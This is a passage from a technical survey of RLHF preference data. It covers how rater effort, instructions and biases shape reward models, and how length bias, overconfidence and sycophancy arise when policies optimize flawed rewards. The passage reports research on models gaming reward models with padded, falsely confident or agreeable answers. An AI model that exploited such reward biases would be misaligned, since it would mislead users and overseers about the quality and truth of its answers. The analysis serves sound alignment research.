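Groups from the same labor pool can be much more alike. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the preferences of the labelers they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy and those of the remaining group with 69.6%. A separate set of labelers, who produced no training data and took no screening test, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original team did. However, these labelers came from the same vendors, so the result is weak evidence of how users or professional writers would judge.

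### Pay and effort

Raters may also differ from writers because they put in less effort. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model a rater who gives each comparison either full attention or none. With probability η the rater judges carefully and prefers answer a with probability p, the share of the whole population that prefers it. Otherwise the rater flips a coin. Answer a then receives a share of the labels equal to

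η · p + (1 − η)/2

Suppose careful raters would choose the long beach summary 75% of the time, but the actual raters pay attention to only 80% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest. They will choose the long summary 70% of the time. Like softmax noise, this kind of inattention can weaken a preference but can't reverse it.

Checking whether raters pay attention is hard because a preference has no correct answer. A developer can compare a rater's labels with an expert's, but careful people disagree about close calls. If the rater and the expert would each pick the more popular answer in a pair 70% of the time, a fully attentive rater agrees with the expert on 58% of pairs, and one who is attentive 80% of the time agrees on 56%. Liu and colleagues estimate that on three of four public data sets, even an ideal expert test would need 100 to 500 pairs per rater to reliably tell good work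 from bad.

One proposal is to show raters some pairs twice and check whether the two labels match. If a careful rater repeats a label 95% of the time, a rater with 80% attention does so 86% of the time. This nine-point difference takes far fewer checks to detect than the difference of less than two points in the expert test.

The developer can then tie pay to the checks. Liu and colleagues model the rater as a worker who weighs money against effort, and the developer as an employer who can't observe attention directly. A bonus contract gives raters a fixed extra payment if they pass enough checks, while a linear contract raises pay in proportion to the share passed. The employer's loss is how much worse off it is than if it could observe attention. With n checks, this loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under the bonus contract and 1/n under the linear one, and no other contract improves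 on the linear rate. Going from 100 to 1,000 checks cuts the loss about tenfold with linear pay but slightly less than fourfold with a bonus. Linear pay rewards every improvement, while a bonus mainly motivates raters who are close to the threshold.

Raters can also save effort by following a shortcut, such as always picking the longer answer, which, unlike flipping coins, can reverse a preference. If raters shared the writers' view of the beach summaries but applied this rule to 62.5% of the pairs, they would choose the long version 70% of the time instead of 20%. The repeated-pair check would not catch them, because a rater who always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent and would earn the full linear payment.

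An early experiment at OpenAI may have run into a shortcut of this sort. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler and colleagues (2019) trained models to summarize Reddit posts and news articles, using comparisons by labelers from the data company Scale AI. The trained models, which the researchers call "smart copiers", mostly copied sentences from the source. Labelers preferred their output to the human-written reference summaries for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. They also preferred the first three sentences of the source, copied verbatim, to the reference summaries for 97% of the posts and 89% of the articles.

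A model trained to imitate the writers' summaries scored higher on ROUGE, a standard measure of shared wording with those summaries, than the model trained only on comparisons. But the labelers preferred the comparison-trained model for 97% of the Reddit posts and 80% of the news articles.

Labelers can quickly confirm that a copied sentence is faithful to its source, so they may reward copying when time is short. The experiment doesn't establish that this was their reason. The human summaries may have been poor, or the labelers may have wanted more detail. The labelers also seem not to have fully shared the researchers' standard. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time but with the labelers only 46% of the time, where chance would give 25%. Ziegler and colleagues warn that using the same labelers for training and evaluation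 is "perilous", because a high score then shows only that the model fits those labelers.

Copying mattered less in the follow-up work by Stiennon and colleagues, who worked more closely with their labelers. For pairs of summaries from one of their trained models, two labelers agreed 70.8% of the time. A rule based only on the amount of copying matched a labeler's choice 56.4% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

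Working conditions could also change what raters reward. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that long periods of stressful or distressing work shift raters' preferences. In their model, the reward depends on the rater's current state, and the labels reflect an average over states. If rested raters chose the long beach summary 50% of the time, exhausted raters chose it 90% of the time, and each state produced half of the labels, the long version would win 70% overall. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not change that. Raters who tired together might also keep agreeing with one another, so an agreement check would not reveal the shift.

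Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not tested this hypothesis, but they offer five predictions, effect-size thresholds and a plan for a pilot study. They acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, with much less from preference ranking. Preference data sets rarely record workload, breaks or what a rater saw earlier in the day, so outsiders would need a developer's private records to test some of the predictions.

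### Different instructions

The InstructGPT project kept the people largely the same but changed their instructions. The contractors who wrote the demonstrations and ranked the model outputs also carried out the main evaluations. They were hired through the freelancing site Upwork and through Scale AI. Ouyang and colleagues screened candidates on both writing and judging. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked outputs, and the researchers checked how often these labels matched their own. Candidates also answered delicate prompts, and the researchers graded the answers from 1 to 7. Finally, candidates said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech. The researchers aimed for about 75% agreement and a writing grade of 6.

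During training, the researchers told labelers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations they reversed this priority, calling truthfulness and harmlessness "what we really care about". Labelers could still favor a much more helpful answer if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the stakes were low. The same labeler could therefore prefer an answer that complied with a harmful request during training and reject it during evaluation. Fitting one reward to both sets of rankings would produce a conflict even if the same people had done all the ranking.

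This change made the instructions differ between training and evaluation, rather than between writing and ranking, and Ouyang and colleagues do not report how many rankings it reversed. They suspect that another instruction, which told labelers to reward epistemic humility (a willingness to admit uncertainty), contributed to InstructGPT's tendency to hedge. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could predict the result accurately and then listed the factors involved.

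The demonstrations and comparisons also came from different prompts. Contractors wrote 89% of the prompts for the training demonstrations, while OpenAI's customers supplied 80% of the prompts for the training comparisons. Demonstrations averaged 38 tokens on the contractors' prompts and 88 tokens on the customers' prompts. A researcher who compared demonstrations with highly ranked outputs without matching the prompts could therefore mistake a difference in prompts for a difference in preferences. Sensitive content, where helpfulness and harmlessness are most likely to conflict, appeared in 0.9% of the demonstration prompts and 6.9% of the comparison prompts.

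Shared instructions don't guarantee a shared standard, because people still have to decide what to do when principles clash. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. A rater who prioritizes reducing anxiety may prefer a reassuring answer, while one who prioritizes referral to experts may prefer an answer that sends the user to a doctor. In two public collections of safety-related comparisons, Buyl and colleagues found that annotators had a great deal of discretion and often used it arbitrarily. Writers face the same choices when they decide what to include, and nothing ensures that they make them as raters do.

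### Writing and judging

The same people, given the same instructions, may reveal different preferences when they write than when they judge. Lodoen and Orchard (2025) report in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that researchers at Anthropic selected annotators who wrote well, expecting them to judge well too, and then observed an agreement rate of 63%. Without a comparison group of weaker writers, we can't tell from that figure whether the expectation was right.

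The MFA writers provide better evidence, since they did both tasks. They earned $75 per excerpt and had no deadline. Yet when they judged blind, they preferred the fine-tuned model's excerpts to those of their fellow writers 58% of the time for quality and 74% for style, recognizing closer imitations than their group had written. The model had trained on the complete works of each author being imitated, whereas the writers had 20 sample passages.

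The writers may not have produced anything like the language model's excerpt because it was beyond their knowledge or skill, but the softmax choice model treats its absence as evidence that the excerpt has low reward. When raters reward an answer that no demonstrator was able to write, the two data sets will conflict even if everyone agrees about what is good.

Judging also gives people information that writing doesn't. The rater in the beach example sees one summary that mentions the bicycle and one that leaves it out, which draws attention to the omission. The writer had to think of the detail unprompted. Seeing both summaries may make the rater's judgment better informed, or it may lead the rater to overvalue whatever differs between them.

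### Why the data can't separate effort from bias

A simple model of effort subtracts a cost from the reward when people write:

P(y | x) ∝ exp(R(x, y) − cost(x, y))

The effort term measures the time and trouble of writing answer y, in the same units as the reward. It is very high for an answer beyond the writer's ability. We fix the temperature at 1 to keep the example simple. The effort term doesn't apply to raters, but they may have a bias, such as a shortcut that favors longer answers.

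For the beach summaries, let Δ be the true reward of the long version minus that of the short one. Let c be the extra cost of writing the long version, and b the amount by which raters overvalue it. The writers' 20% and the raters' 70% then give two equations:

Δ − c = log(20/80) = −1.39

Δ + b = log(70/30) = 0.85

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives b + c = 2.23 before rounding. The data determine this sum but not b and c separately, because there are two equations and three unknowns.

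| Explanation | Extra writing cost c | Rater bias b | True advantage of the long summary Δ | Long summaries under the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writers save effort, raters are unbiased | 2.23 | 0 | 0.85 | 70% |
| The summaries are equally good | 1.39 | 0.85 | 0 | 50% |
| Cost and bias are equal | 1.12 | 1.12 | −0.27 | 43% |
| Raters are biased, writing costs are equal | 0 | 2.23 | −1.39 | 20% |

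Every row predicts exactly the same behavior, so more demonstrations and comparisons would measure the gap of 2.23 more precisely without favoring any explanation. Testing the model on held-out data wouldn't distinguish between them either. Statisticians call such quantities non-identifiable. The likelihood-ratio test in the previous section can detect that the writers and raters disagree but can't attribute the disagreement to either group.

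The same is true with any number of answers. If we add any function f(x, y) to both the reward and the writing cost and subtract it from the rater bias, the predicted writing and ratings stay the same.

If the extra effort and the bias are both at least zero, Δ lies between −1.39 and 0.85, so either summary could still be better. But the extra effort may be negative, since cutting a summary to 21 words can take more work than leaving it at 28. In that case, the short version's true advantage is larger than the writers' choices suggest.

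A developer who learns a reward only from comparisons implicitly sets b to zero and attributes the whole gap to the writers. A developer who treats demonstrations as the standard sets c to zero and attributes the gap to the raters. Either choice may be reasonable, but justifying it requires evidence from outside the two data sets.

### A crossed experiment

An experiment could supply some of that evidence by varying the people, the task and the instructions separately. Writers and raters would each do both tasks under both sets of instructions, using the same prompts, which gives eight combinations. Participants would not know who wrote a text and would never judge their own. The researchers would assign the instructions at random and keep hourly pay constant. An ordinary training project includes only two of these combinations, writers writing under their instructions and raters judging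 under theirs, so all three factors change together.

Suppose in such an experiment the writers produce the long beach summary 20% of the time, as before. When they judge under their own instructions, they choose it 45% of the time, and under the raters' instructions 55%. The raters choose it 70% of the time. In log-odds, the scale of the implied rewards, the change from writing to judging accounts for 1.19 of the gap between writers and raters, the change in instructions for 0.40, and the difference between the groups for 0.65. Testing the remaining combinations would show whether these effects depend on one another, for instance if the instructions affect judging but not writing.

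The 1.19 would still reflect both the effort of writing and any bias that appears only in judging. To separate them, the researchers could give some writers both a short and a long draft and let them submit either one unchanged. If the writers then submit the long draft much more often, effort probably kept them from writing longer summaries, though seeing the two drafts side by side might also introduce a rater's bias. For raters, the researchers could require a written reason for each choice, as Chakrabarty and colleagues did, or ask them to use the summary to advise the poster before rating it. If the preference for length then disappears, the raters were probably using length as a shortcut.

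The experiment would be expensive because half of the combinations require new writing. Detecting a difference of 0.4 in log-odds between two combinations, with the usual 80% power at the 5% significance level, takes about 400 independent observations in each, so the combinations that require new writing would need about 1,600 texts. At the $75 per excerpt that the MFA writers earned, these would cost about $120,000, although short summaries should be much cheaper.

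The literary study comes closest to this design. Its MFA writers both wrote and judged, and general readers judged the same pairs blind. The study shows how the two groups differ as judges, apart from the effect of pay, and how one group's writing compares with its own taste. But the general readers wrote nothing, and everyone judged under the same instructions. InstructGPT's contractors both wrote and ranked, and they worked under two sets of priorities. But the researchers changed the priorities between training and evaluation instead of assigning them at random, and the writing and ranking used different prompts.

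A developer who already has demonstrators and raters could add one of the missing combinations by having the demonstrators judge a sample of the raters' pairs under the raters' instructions. This would be cheap, since the MFA readers' judgments of quality cost a tenth as much as their excerpts. If the demonstrators make the same choices as the raters, a difference in taste between the groups is unlikely to explain the conflict, and the developer can look at the instructions and the effort of writing instead.

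## Length: raters choose longer answers than demonstrators write

The Reddit summaries from 2020 allow a direct check for a conflict over length, because labelers compared Reddit users' summaries of their own posts with a model's. Stiennon and colleagues kept only posts whose summaries had between 24 and 48 tokens, which limited how much length could matter. Their largest model trained on comparisons, with 6.7 billion parameters, learned to write longer summaries than the users did, and labelers preferred the model's summaries about 70% of the time.

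The researchers then used a regression to estimate the labelers' choices if both summaries had been equally long. The model's share fell by about 5 percentage points, to about 65%. Its advantage in implied reward fell from 0.85 to 0.62, so length accounts for roughly a quarter of the advantage. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that labelers also rated the same model's summaries of news articles above the human-written references, even after controlling for length.

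Even the quarter associated with length may not be bias. A longer summary can cover more of the post, and a regression on length attributes the effect of that extra coverage to length.

Stiennon and colleagues found that their reward model favored length more than their labelers did. They had people edit summaries to improve them. When an edit also shortened the summary, labelers preferred the edited version about 76% of the time, but the reward model gave it the higher score slightly less than two-thirds of the time. Reinforcement learning optimizes for the reward model's score, so answers can grow longer than the raters would want.

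### How a slight preference makes answers much longer

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined length at every stage of the pipeline, using the 7-billion-parameter Llama model and three sets of comparisons. WebGPT contains people's judgments of long answers to general questions. Stack contains pairs of answers from technical question-and-answer sites, ranked by readers' upvotes. RLCD contains pairs of dialogue responses produced by prompting a model for a better and a worse response, without human raters.

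| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer is preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of learned reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens per answer in the comparisons | 169 | 236 | 45 |
| Average tokens before reinforcement learning | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after reinforcement learning | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
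| Win rate over the fine-tuned model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the fine-tuned model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The WebGPT raters favored longer answers only slightly. But when the reward model scored eight answers to the same prompt, its scores correlated with length at 0.72, and reinforcement learning more than doubled the length of the policy's answers. On all three data sets, the final answers were longer than the average answer in the comparisons.

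Singhal and colleagues estimated how much of the reward gain came from length by grouping answers into 20-token length bands and measuring the gain within each band. On WebGPT, only 2% of the gain remained, but that figure is fragile because the fine-tuned and final models' answers hardly overlapped in length. With a stronger KL penalty, the lengths overlapped more, and 15% of the gain was unrelated to length.

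Part of the explanation is how the reward model learns. Singhal and colleagues tracked how confidently it ranked each training pair. Its confidence stayed near zero for most pairs, so it had learned little from them. The longer answer had won in most of the pairs it ranked confidently and correctly, while the shorter answer had won in most of those it ranked confidently but wrongly.

Reinforcement learning can amplify the preference for long answers even if the reward model is accurate. Suppose a fine-tuned model gives long and short answers equally often, and the reward model has learned exactly the WebGPT raters' 55.7% preference for long ones. The reward for a long answer is then higher by log(55.7/44.3), or 0.23. With a KL penalty weight of λ = 0.1, the optimal policy gives the long answer 91% of the time.

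Singhal and colleagues also replaced the learned reward with one that depends on length alone:

1 − |len(y)/L − 1|

where len(y) is the answer's length and L is a target of 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The resulting policies beat the fine-tuned models about as often as the policies with learned rewards did. The judges were language models standing in for people, and they may have favored length too. But length alone doesn't explain these wins. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight samples from the fine-tuned model gave answers of 141 tokens that won only 48% of the time, while the length-trained policy won 56% with 118 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the policy had to become more descriptive in order to write more.

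### Information and padding

Raters may be right to choose longer answers. Someone who asks for a week-by-week training plan wants a long answer, and many WebGPT questions need an explanation that may not fit in 100 tokens.

One way to find out whether raters reward mere padding is to show them a padded answer. For the beach post, they could compare the author's 21 words with a 28-word version that stretches the same content. Suppose they choose the padded version 60% of the time, while still choosing the informative long version over the short one 70% of the time. If the padding has no value, the first result measures their bias:

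b = log(60/40) = 0.41

In the previous section, demonstrations and comparisons alone couldn't separate rater bias b from writing effort c, but estimating b at 0.41 lets us separate them. The true advantage of the informative summary is 0.85 − 0.41 = 0.44, and the extra effort of writing it is 1.39 + 0.44 = 1.83. An unbiased rater would choose the long summary 61% of the time, and most of the gap between writers and raters would come from effort. If padding wastes the reader's time, its true value is below zero and the bias is larger than 0.41.

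Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* on models that judge answers, including four reward models and three language models acting as evaluators. For each of 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models, a language model rewrote an answer to make it wordier, then rewrote the wordy version to remove the extra words. Because both versions were rewrites, comparing them separates the effect of length from the effect of rewriting. The judging models preferred the wordier version 60.1% of the time.

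Three people also judged each pair. The correlation between a feature's strength and people's choices, averaged over length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, was −0.12. For a strong reward model's choices, it was +0.36. So when the researchers exaggerated these features, people on average mildly disliked them, while the reward model tended to score responses with them higher. The figure for length alone may differ from these averages.

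The wordier answers also added information. In one published example, the short answer lists three benefits of exercise. The wordy one names jogging and cycling, recommends 30 minutes a day and mentions the stress hormone cortisol. A judge who prefers the wordy answer may be rewarding those details.

Mathematics problems make it easier to hold the content fixed. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) collected three answers to each of a set of grade-school problems: a correct answer averaging 171 words, an incorrect one averaging 184, and a wordier version of the correct one averaging 477. A reward model that ignores length should favor the correct answer over the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is the original or the wordier version.

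None of the five reward models did. An older one, based on the DeBERTa language model, did no better than chance when the answers had ordinary lengths but usually picked the correct answer when it was verbose. Several newer models, near the top of a recent leaderboard, picked the correct answer less often when it was verbose, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Developers had trained these models on data curated to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overshoot. Length bias in a reward model can therefore oppose the raters' preference for longer answers as well as exaggerate it.

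### What the corrections cost

**Length-balanced pairs.** This correction changes the comparison data. Singhal and colleagues grouped pairs by the length difference between the preferred and rejected answers, in bins of 10 tokens. They then discarded pairs until the bins were balanced, so that preferred answers were, for example, 20 tokens longer as often as 20 tokens shorter.

On Stack, the reward model's correlation with length fell from 0.55 to −0.09. The policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, and the simulated judges preferred them to the ordinary pipeline's answers 57% of the time. But the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons fell from 70% to 61.9% on Stack, from 61.5% to 52.6% (barely above chance) on WebGPT, and from 80% to 73.1% on RLCD, where the correlation with length was still 0.62.

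Some loss of accuracy is inevitable, because the held-out labels favor longer answers too. But balancing also discards evidence. If longer answers win 700 of 1,000 pairs because they are more complete, balancing leaves 600 pairs in which length appears irrelevant.

*Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) balances the data only partially. If the longer answer wins in a share f of the pairs, sampling changes that share to σ((2f − 1)/τ), with an adjustable τ. With τ = 1, a share of 70% becomes 60%. A very small τ makes the imbalance worse. For example, τ = 0.1 turns 70% into 98%.

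Adding preference pairs can do less harm than removing them. Singhal and colleagues added pairs in which a rejected answer to the prompt beat a preferred answer to a different prompt. On WebGPT, this halved the correlation between reward and length, to 0.35, and slightly raised accuracy, to 62.5%. Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs in which the answer that exaggerates a feature, such as length, loses. Across the five features they studied, the reward models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with little or no loss of performance on RewardBench.

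A model's answers can also get longer as it repeatedly trains on them. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) try to preserve across training rounds the mix of qualities, such as clarity and conciseness, that decided the original human comparisons. They report less length bias, although their method doesn't target length.

**A linear penalty.** The developer subtracts a fixed amount α for each token or character:

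r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − α · len(y)

A length penalty needs no new reward model, but it penalizes a word of padding as much as a word the user asked for. When Singhal and colleagues added one during reinforcement learning, training failed on WebGPT and Stack. On RLCD, answers shrank from 94 tokens to 72, and simulated judges preferred them to the ordinary pipeline's answers only 44% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues put the penalty inside the loss for training the reward model:

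−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) − ρ · [len(y_w) − len(y_l)])

where ρ is the penalty per token. They subtract the same length term again when they use the trained model. A flexible reward model can undo this correction. It fits the labels best by adding ρ per token to its own score, and the later subtraction removes exactly that amount, which leaves the ordinary reward. Any benefit must therefore come from a model that can't fully make this adjustment or stops training before it does.

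In 2024, Chen and colleagues proposed a reward model with two heads, which are final layers that each turn the model's internal representation into a score. Training makes the sum of the two scores predict the raters' choices, while one score tracks length and the other stays uncorrelated with it. The developer discards the length head before reinforcement learning, so they don't have to choose a length penalty by hand.

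The drawback is that the length head can also capture quality. Suppose each useful fact is worth 0.3 and takes ten tokens, and the answers in the data differ only in how many facts they include. The length head can then account for every choice by assigning 0.03 per token, leaving the quality head nothing to learn. Bu and colleagues (2025), as cited by Fein and colleagues, found that methods for separating length from quality often overcorrect and perform poorly downstream.

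**Intervention at inference.** These methods change a trained reward model's internal activations each time it scores an answer. Fein and colleagues average the activations for verbose correct answers, subtract the average for concise correct ones, and scale the result to length one. This gives a direction p. They then replace each activation h with

h − (p · h)p

which removes everything that lies along that direction. In the mathematics test, this reduced the gap between verbose and concise answers without lowering accuracy on the concise ones. It also left accuracy on RewardBench 2 largely intact.

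Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, edit individual neurons instead. They find the neurons whose activations correlate most strongly with length or one of four other surface features, and fix those activations at their median values. They compare this method with a linear penalty and with a regression that estimates the reward due to length and subtracts it. The table shows their results for one reward model, FsfairX, and for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after DPO training on preferences that FsfairX assigned.

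| | No correction | Linear penalty | Length regression | Neuron editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the better answer is longer | 95.1% | 93.5% | 93.5% | 95.3% |
| Accuracy when the better answer is shorter | 77.9% | 85.1% | 86.0% | 78.0% |
| Accuracy when the better answer has more elaborate style | 88.4% | 82.4% | 59.6% | 89.0% |
| Accuracy when the better answer has plainer style | 49.8% | 59.6% | 80.1% | 49.0% |
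| Trained model's answer length (characters) | 2,368 | 1,881 | 1,929 | 2,345 |
| Trained model's win rate | 49.7% | 46.9% | 47.1% | 51.2% |
| Win rate adjusted for length | 37.8% | 44.0% | 43.1% | 39.5% |

The linear penalty and the regression improve accuracy where the better answer is shorter or plainer and reduce it elsewhere. For the regression, these gains and losses nearly cancel, and overall accuracy on that benchmark stays at 71.3%. Neuron editing avoids the trade-off on this reward model largely because it corrects so little. The trained model's answers become only 1% shorter.

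GPT-4 Turbo compared the trained model's answers with its own. Both length corrections lowered the model's raw win rate but raised its length-adjusted win rate. The raw rate may be fairer if users asked for the missing detail, while the adjusted rate is more useful if the missing words were padding.

### Reward bias substitution

Correcting for length leaves the reward model's other biases in place. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue that removing one bias can shift optimization pressure onto features correlated with it. In their example, a length penalty favors confident answers because hedging takes words, and reward models already tend to score hedged answers lower. In the tests by Fein and colleagues, adding an expression of uncertainty to the correct answer reduced reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

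A small calculation shows how fixing length can make hedging worse. Suppose length and hedging each have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one in the initial policy's answers, with a correlation of 0.5 and a joint normal distribution. The reward gives +0.5 for each unit of length and −0.4 for each unit of hedging. With a KL coefficient of 1, optimization changes average hedging by

0.5 × 0.5 − 0.4 = −0.15

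The first term is positive because longer answers contain more hedges. If the developer removes the reward for length, the first term disappears and hedging changes by −0.4. The reward for length had been offsetting much of the penalty on hedging.

Lamparth and colleagues tested this by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and a recent reward model from the Skywork family. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens and ran each setting four times. As the penalty rose, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens and multiple-choice accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed the same. But average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model writes its own answer, fell from 56% to 41%. Confidence also became less predictive of correctness, as the chance that a correct answer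 carried more confidence than an incorrect one fell from 0.72 to 0.65.

Without the penalty, training left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes. It is less clear that the rise in confidence caused the loss of accuracy, because shorter answers leave less room to work out a response, which could lower accuracy on its own. The penalty may also have been stronger than necessary, since the reward model was one of the five that Fein and colleagues tested, and several of those already penalized verbose answers.

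Standard tests of reward models can miss this problem because they use a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a correction can look identical on such a set whether it succeeds, shifts the bias to another feature or overcorrects. In their construction, only the initial policy differs between these cases. Telling them apart requires optimizing a policy against the corrected reward, then measuring the policy's true quality and features such as confidence and sycophancy.

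They also retested a published regression method meant to remove the relationship between reward and length. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, the average absolute correlation across all answers fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newer reward models had a negative correlation with length after the correction, and for three of them it was stronger than the correlation before the correction. On mathematics problems, all five reward models ended with a positive correlation. For one reward model, choosing the highest-scoring of several answers after the correction reduced accuracy on these problems by 3.6 points.

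This can happen when prompts are pooled. Suppose difficult questions attract longer answers and higher rewards, but length makes no difference to reward among answers to the same question. Reward and length are then correlated across the whole data set. Subtracting that relationship from the rewards makes shorter answers to each question score higher, although there was no length bias within questions to correct. This affects training because reinforcement learning depends on differences between answers to the same prompt.

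Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections for length and other biases and found that none had enough reported results to rule out substitution. Twelve improved a measure of true quality after optimization, but their evaluations didn't track the other features needed to rule it out. Five, including one by Bu and colleagues, reduced true quality in at least one setting. For the remaining 13, true quality wasn't measured after optimization.

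### Demonstrations as a reference for length

None of these corrections uses how much a demonstrator wrote in reply to a particular prompt. A developer could set the target L in the length-only reward separately for each prompt, based on its demonstration, and penalize the policy for departing from it in either direction. Unlike a linear penalty, this would allow long answers on prompts where demonstrators wrote them.

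Writers may have stopped early to save effort, but the relative lengths of their answers could still be useful. Suppose they write 30 tokens for a simple question and 120 for a difficult one, and saving effort shortens every answer by the same proportion. Both answers are then too short, but the ratio of four to one is correct. The developer could keep that ratio and set the overall length using comparisons that control for padding. However, writers may shorten long answers by a larger proportion. A writer who is paid per answer gains much more by leaving out half of a 400-token explanation than by trimming a 30-token answer.

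There is little direct evidence on whether preferred answers are longer than demonstrations for the same prompts. The Reddit summaries are the clearest case, but the people who wrote them weren't writing to the labelers' standard, and the limit of 24 to 48 tokens excluded shorter and longer ones. In Stack, where people wrote both answers in each comparison, the one with more upvotes was longer 59.6% of the time. Readers there apparently wanted longer answers than the typical writer provided, although upvotes may also depend on when an answer appeared or who wrote it.

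A developer who has demonstrations and preference comparisons for the same prompts could measure the length difference directly and fairly easily. For each prompt, the developer would take the logarithm of the ratio of the preferred answer's length to the demonstration's length, then average over prompts. If this log ratio has a standard deviation of 0.5, about 200 prompts are enough to detect a 10% difference with the usual 80% power. The developer should also compare the rejected answers with the demonstrations in the same way, because a model that always writes more than people do will produce longer preferred answers even if the raters ignore length.

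## Agreement: when raters reward text that sides with the user

To tell sycophancy from justified agreement, researchers have to decide which of the user's claims hold up.

Researchers at Anthropic provided the original evidence that raters reward agreement. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analyzed HH-RLHF, the collection of comparisons that the AIHF experiments later used. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each of 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted the raters' choices with

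P(a preferred to b) = σ(Σ α_i · φ_i)

where φ_i is 1 if response a has more of feature i, −1 if b has more, and 0 if they are level. This is a Bradley–Terry model whose reward is a weighted sum of features, with the weights α_i estimated from the data. It predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters.

Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors of the raters' choices. But each feature had a small effect, changing the probability that raters preferred a response by at most about 6 percentage points. Raters also rewarded truthfulness.

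In a separate test, Sharma and colleagues showed crowdworkers two replies to a user who stated a common misconception. One reply corrected the user and explained why, and the other argued persuasively that the user was right. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognize. They were rating replies addressed to someone else and couldn't search the internet, so some may have chosen the agreeable reply because it convinced them. Raters can therefore favor agreement because they don't know the user is wrong, as well as because they want to please.

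### Agreement with valid and invalid claims

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026), a study from Meta, separates warranted from unwarranted agreement. Its grader, a language model, first finds each claim the user makes and gives it one of seven labels: valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, religious or value-based, or unverifiable. It then rates the response from 0 (strongly challenges the claim) to 6 (explicitly endorses it). A response that fails to challenge a claim that needs correction counts as inappropriate agreement. The grader matched the majority label of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 examples, and expert labels on 93% of 99 others.

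The researchers applied the grader to 41,783 instances from three human preference datasets. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers choose the more helpful response as if they had written the request themselves. In Chatbot Arena, real users vote on responses, usually from two different models. In Community Alignment, annotators from five countries choose among four responses, which the researchers split into pairs.

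Each margin in the table is the share of comparisons in which the preferred response was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable. For inappropriate agreement, the margin compares how often only the preferred response had the fault with how often only the other response did.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 18,060 | 12,759 | 32,891 |
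| Preferred response more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred response less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Margin, all claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Margin, valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Margin, contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Margin, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |
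| Margin, inappropriate agreement | +2.3% | +2.0% | +0.1% |

Community Alignment shows almost no overall preference for agreement. In HH-RLHF, the margin in favor of agreement is much larger for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones, as one would expect if raters mostly reward agreement when the user's claim is valid. If raters generally rewarded flattery, all three collections should show a clear preference for agreement, even with invalid claims.

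Raters also dislike unjustified disagreement. In Chatbot Arena, when only one of two responses wrongly challenged a valid claim, voters chose the other response 74% of the time. Some of raters' apparent preference for agreement is therefore a reasonable dislike of being wrongly corrected.

The small margins for inappropriate agreement understate the raters' preference, however, because in most pairs both responses agreed inappropriately or neither did. Among pairs where only one response did, raters chose that response about 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. In the first two collections, the preference is about as strong as the WebGPT raters' preference for longer answers, which reinforcement learning greatly amplified. These shares don't control for length or style, so the raters may have been rewarding something else about the agreeable responses.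 But random grading errors would make a real preference look weaker.

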